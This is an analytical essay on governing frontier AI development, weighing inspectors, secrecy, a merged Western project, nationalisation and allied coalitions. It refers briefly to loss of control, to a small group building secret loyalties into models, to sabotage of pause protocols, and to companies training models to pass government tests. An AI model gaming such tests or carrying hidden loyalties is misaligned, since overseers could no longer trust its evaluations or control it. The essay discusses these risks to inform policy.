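Each of these channels has some use, and a democracy with all of them is better placed than China, where the courts and the legislature answer to the Party that would be running the project. But the channels tend to work slowly. The phone-records programme ran for years before an open court ruled on it, and the people in charge of a frontier model might have only months to act. To be of any use in that time, overseers would have to be on site with their own technical staff before the dangerous training run began.

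### Partners as inspectors

A consortium would start with some of these people already inside, because each member would want its own experts to check what it was paying for. Argentina and Brazil have a similar arrangement for nuclear material. The two countries had worried about each other's nuclear programmes, and since the early 1990s a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The inspectors know the technology because they work with it at home, and they have good reason to inspect carefully.

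The public might still learn very little. Intelligence agencies usually share secrets on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing them on. Under that rule, a Dutch expert could find a serious fault in an American data centre and be unable to tell the Dutch parliament. Every member government could know about an accident that none of their voters had heard of. The members might all prefer this secrecy, since each would otherwise have to explain to its citizens why it had paid for the project.

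Members also have reasons to go easy on one another. A government that wants a bigger share of the computing power may drop a complaint to get it. Having several sets of inspectors also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them to help build its atomic bomb. Khan was not an inspector, but his case shows that one person with access can leak important secrets.

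### How much has to stay secret?

Secrecy can help safety as well as security, because theft shortens the lead that lets a careful developer wait. If METR had published Anthropic's redacted evidence, less careful developers might have used it to move faster. The government has another reason to keep its test questions secret, because companies could train their models to pass them. Collecting details of every company's best models in one place also creates a target for spies, a danger the Congressional Research Service raises about the American review.

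The case for openness is that secrecy also hides errors. The people who run a project decide what is too sensitive to reveal, and they can easily mistake a document that would embarrass them for one that would help an enemy.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors can check a project without making it public. Suppose that 2,000 people already have access to a secret system and that a government admits 20 inspectors. If each of the 2,020 is equally likely to be a spy, the inspectors raise the risk of a leak by about 1 percent of its existing level. If one system in ten is dangerous, and the inspectors raise the chance of noticing the danger from 30 to 70 percent, they catch one more dangerous system in every 25 systems inspected. These figures are again invented, and inspectors who could see the whole project would be more tempting to recruit than an average employee.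 A leak would have to be far worse than an undetected dangerous system to justify keeping all 20 inspectors out.

The public also needs different information than a thief would want. De Mooy argues that the government could keep its technical findings classified but publish how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. It could also publish the level of capability that triggers a review, as it did for decades with the strength of encryption that companies could export. A developer might then keep a model just under the threshold, so officials would need the right to review models below it too. An outsider who knew that a review had lasted three weeks and ended in a refusal could at least ask why, and a legislator could ask in a closed session and insist on seeing the evidence.

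## Would moving the lead to a national project or a coalition make development safer?

Companies hold the lead in December 2026, so a government or a coalition would first have to take it from them. Companies, researchers and rival states would start reacting as soon as they expected this, perhaps long before the new managers made any decisions about safety. Even a project that would be careful once running could make development less safe overall if the transition to it was dangerous enough.

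### One Western project instead of several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined such a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its clearest benefit is that Western developers would stop racing one another. It would also leave fewer organisations able to make a fatal mistake on their own. Rendall and colleagues call this danger the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer settles the outcome for everybody. Suppose that three American companies and one Chinese developer each independently have a 10 percent chance of going ahead with a system that is too dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does so is

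1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent.

If the American companies merge into one project that is as careful as each of them was, the overall chance of an error falls to 19 percent. The merger would stop helping only if the project's own chance of error rose to 27 percent, nearly three times that of a single company.

Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could restrain several companies by regulating them. Competition can also lead companies to try to outdo each other on safety, and it gives them a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems.

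A merger would remove those rivals. Most of the people who understood the technology well enough to recognise malpractice would then work for the project, and they could no longer leave for a rival. Jan Leike did so in 2024, when he left OpenAI and continued his alignment research at Anthropic. But employees and newspapers also expose faults, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's weak monitoring.

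A merger could also make a pause politically harder. If a president took over the AI companies to beat China, pausing a year later would look like giving up, even if the American lead had grown.

The effect on model theft is unclear. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security, but it would be a more valuable target and might come under serious attack before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal models and would have a stronger motive.

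Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. One project with close ties to the US government would have no Western competitor with similar systems. A small group could more easily seize permanent control, for instance by building secret loyalties into the models. The project's founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring these checks.

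They think a merger would make little difference to loss of control, which matters most near the brink. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and admit that a large enough risk might change the balance. Someone with a much higher estimate could therefore accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger. But concentrated power is also a safety problem, because outsiders cannot stop a project that nobody can overrule.

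### How China might respond

Pooling chips in a single project could lengthen the American lead, but Hadshar and Davidson list reasons why it might not. The project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

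The takeover would also take time. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, the takeover stops its frontier work for three months, and pooled chips then let it work 30 percent faster than before. Only the seven-month figure comes from data. The table gives the lead in months of work at the original pace and assumes that China speeds up as soon as the takeover begins.

| How much China speeds up | American lead after the handover | Further time to regain a seven-month lead |
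|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.0 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 3.7 months | 16.5 months |
| 20% | 3.4 months | 3 years |
| 30% | 3.1 months | Never |

The lead is smallest just after a takeover, so a takeover shortly before the critical point in development would put the new managers under the most pressure at the worst time. The three-month pause might help if alignment researchers could use the time, but the takeover would disrupt their work too.

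China's response may also depend on how the project treats other AI developers. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a successful American national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. Trying to block China's developers would give China another reason to hurry or to attack the project. China might still be unable to keep up if it lacked chips, which Hadshar and Davidson give as one way they could be wrong.

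### Taking over a company

Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely. The government could pay the market price, which would run to trillions of dollars, or it could seize the companies and face strong opposition in Congress and the courts. In 2024, when Belfield was writing, technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, and much of that depended on AI. Taking their AI profits could bring down the stock market. The government would also want the companies to cooperate willingly. Belfield expects a partnership in which the companies still make money from frontier AI. This would make it easier to move the lead to a national project, but it would preserve some of the commercial pressure that the move was supposed to remove.

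Expecting a takeover could itself affect safety. In June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). Owners who expect to lose a company have less reason to protect it. In the earlier hypothetical example, the owners of a company worth $1.4 trillion spent $5 billion to halve a 1 percent risk of ruin, because this saved them $7 billion in expected losses. If they thought there was an even chance that the government would confiscate the company without compensation anyway, the same precaution would save them only $3.5 billion, less than it cost, and they would not take it. The threat could have the opposite effect if owners believed that an accident would trigger the takeover and that good behaviour would prevent it.

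### Belfield's ranking

Belfield ranked three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 the best and 3 the worst.

| Property | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | It keeps its models from people who might misuse them | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys a system only after rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
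| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to use it against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks companies last on safety because they face commercial pressure and some of the harm they cause falls on others. A national project ranks second because its leaders might still rush to gain an advantage. The allied project ranks first because several governments would share its decisions and its members would include the main producers of advanced chips, which should give it a clearer lead.

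National projects rank last on three properties because other states might fear an attack and one government would hold so much power. They rank first on security because they can vet staff strictly. Belfield noted that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

The safer the option, the less feasible it is. Companies already run frontier projects, a government would have to build or seize one, and an allied project would need several governments and companies to agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that a global project might require unprecedented coordination, and adds that it could become more powerful than any one of its member states.

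These ranks are one author's judgement from September 2024, in a paper that presents the case for an allied project. They show the order of the candidates but not how much safer one is than the next, so the national project could be almost as safe as the allied one or barely safer than a company. Belfield calls the question a major debate that the paper does not try to resolve.

Whether a national project is safer than companies matters even to people who want a coalition, because a failed attempt to form a coalition could leave a national project in its place. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a loss of control is 20 percent under companies and 12 percent under a coalition, and that the US government takes over the companies while it negotiates with its allies. If the talks fail, it keeps control of them as a national project. If the risk under a national project is 18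 percent, which fits Belfield's order, the attempt reduces the risk whether or not the talks succeed. If it is 25 percent, the attempt reduces the overall risk only if the talks have more than about a 38 percent chance of success.

Belfield's gradual route avoids that gamble. The allies would agree on a pilot project, expand it if it worked, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. But until the remaining projects joined, the partnership would be one more competitor in the race. If the United States instead went alone, the allies it shut out could shorten its lead by withholding chips, chip-making machines and researchers.

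### Investors as owners, governments as rule-makers

Bostrom would leave frontier AI with companies. In his proposed model, open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and people and governments around the world can buy shares. He thinks the current arrangement already roughly fits this model, so the proposal is partly an argument against nationalisation.

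The main safety benefit is that foreign investors would have less to fear from the company's success, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model. A purely American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership. Investors would also give the company some independence from the government that regulates it. Bostrom hopes this independence would make it harder for either the company or the government to seize control. Because this arrangement relies on existing company law, it could be ready sooner than a treaty organisation.

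Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects a little less urgent. He also leaves the detailed safety rules to governments, so the model would be only as safe as those rules. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several, but he sees a case for licensing only one if a leading developer might need to pause. That would end the domestic race, but the company's shareholders would still bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

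A rapid rise in AI capabilities would also be difficult to govern. Bostrom compares the task to running a military campaign, which nobody can do by issuing regulations. Officials might have to meet the company's managers regularly or work inside the company, and the more closely they worked together, the more the company would resemble a national project. Some of the proposed protections for investors could also make an emergency harder to manage. Placing data centres abroad would stop one government from seizing them all, but it could also stop that government from shutting them all down.

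Events in 2026 moved American companies both towards this model and away from it. Anthropic's share sale let the public invest, but the founders' special share lets a foreign fund buy part of the profits without gaining much say. The company's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that a company may have little protection from the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawsuit named 17 federal departments and agencies as well as the Pentagon. The paper argues that the government is now choosing which companies may build the AI it depends on, and under what terms. If so, officials could, without buying any shares, take away much of the independence that Bostrom values.

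### Seven safety features for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it should start one.

| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report risks at set intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a dangerous ability appears |
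| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run at once, and longer halts need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts can refuse permission to train a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine safety procedures, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals and prepare for theft, military threats or a decision to stop |
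| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do when they help with research |

The pause rules are the most detailed. An employee who suspected an imminent danger would need only one designated colleague to carry out a pause. The employee might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would decide about a long pause. Developers would also have to stop before and after pretraining, before using a model internally and before giving it new permissions, and each time convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

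Letting any employee stop a run creates an opening for sabotage. Requiring senior approval for longer halts limits the damage, but a saboteur could halt the run again. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that employees instead request a pause and reviewers decide quickly. This would be safer against saboteurs but slower in an emergency.

The model for reporting dangers too large for the project to handle is CRITIC, an American system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one, but faster delivery helps only if the president is willing to act on the message.

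An important advantage of a single project, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that it could set one limit at which development must stop, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But the project could still fear being overtaken by China, and might accept more risk for that reason.

Most of the seven features do not require a government-run project. A company could already let its engineers halt a training run, and Congress could require every developer to do so. The board would be harder to reproduce in a company, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it legal authority over the project's leaders. But if the president could dismiss the board's members at will, a national project might have the same weakness as a company whose founders can replace the directors. The Pentagon's January memorandum, which listed testing among the obstacles to speed,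 suggests that the current department would not adopt these features without pressure.

### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

Much of the American debate in 2026 was about money. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. In June, President Trump was reportedly considering a public stake too, though no legal mechanism for one existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). David Sacks opposed government stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

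A small stake would give officials a financial reason to approve releases without letting the government decide when to train or stop. Five percent of a company worth $1.4 trillion is $70 billion. If a delay lowered the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7 billion on paper, and the regulator who ordered the delay would have to defend that loss.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for full government control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also cited a bill Anthropic was promoting that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*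 (2026), published three days later, argued that the owners should receive nothing. Ackerman sees the takeover as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

If developers believe they may be building something that could kill everyone, people have good reason not to leave the decision to them, but the government would not necessarily decide better. Ackerman himself objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State", yet the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who directs that state. The Act may also be the wrong tool. Belfield describes it as mainly a way to put government orders ahead of others, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether a president could use it to take over AI development without Congress or the courts.

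Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as public stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks that competition among many companies reveals which ideas work, whereas officials who owned AI systems would have to pick the winning firms and technologies themselves. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

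This argument is strong for ordinary software but weaker for AI that is close to becoming dangerous, where safety may require slower development. Variety still matters for alignment, though, because if a single project chose the wrong method for controlling its models, no other Western developer would be trying a different one. Thierer's alternative works only if general rules can stop a dangerous training run, and no American law yet allows officials to stop one on safety grounds.

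In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) offered a more conditional plan. If the companies failed financially, the government would turn their research into national laboratories supervised by Congress and run their data centres like public utilities. The laboratories would aim to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and public benefits. Keeping to those aims would slow the frontier more than any change of ownership by itself. But Anthropic's successful share sale in November makes such a financial failure look distant. One reader of the essay found the plan logical but saw no sign that the current government would act for the common good.

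### Why the verdicts differ

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a good national project and good regulation of several companies would both depend on the US government doing its job well. If the government regulates badly, the companies still have whatever caution they would exercise on their own, but if it owns the project and runs it badly, it can remove that caution everywhere at once. Distrust of the government is therefore a stronger argument against a takeover than against regulation, unless the companies are so reckless that their own caution adds almost no safety.

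Belfield also disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson about how much a merger would add to regulation. Belfield supports regulation as an early step, but ranks companies last on safety because of competition. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could probably control the worst effects of that competition, though they admit that writing good rules for such a new field is hard. They suggest requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system, which would provide much of what Hastings-Woodhouse wants from a single project. They also describe a narrower merger, in which one project would do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share slightly less advanced models with companies that adapt and sell them. This would put the most dangerous step under one authority while preserving some competition.

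They also disagree about how China would respond. Belfield argues that bringing in allies would secure a long lead and make it easier to reassure adversaries. Hadshar and Davidson expect a Western merger to make China speed up and steal more. Bostrom proposes offering rivals shares but doubts that they would stop competing. These predictions are untested because no government has merged its frontier developers.

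A short timeline favours existing institutions. Belfield wrote that building the proposed international institutions might take years or decades. If AI systems able to build their successors were only a year away, the realistic choices would be companies under existing or hastily written rules, or an emergency seizure by an unprepared government. With more time, governments could try arrangements without a single owner. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

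Some preparations would be useful under any owner, such as better security and tools for checking what data centres are doing. A RAND strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends spending money now to keep the American government's options open. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would benefit if nationalisation remained only an option. Even so, waiting has an advantage, because a government that regulates companies can still take them over later, but it would struggle to recreate several independent companies after merging their staff, chips and models. The advantage disappears if the government waits so long that it has to act in a crisis.

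President Trump's Super Intelligence Force may soon influence whether the lead moves to a national project or a coalition. The group, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).
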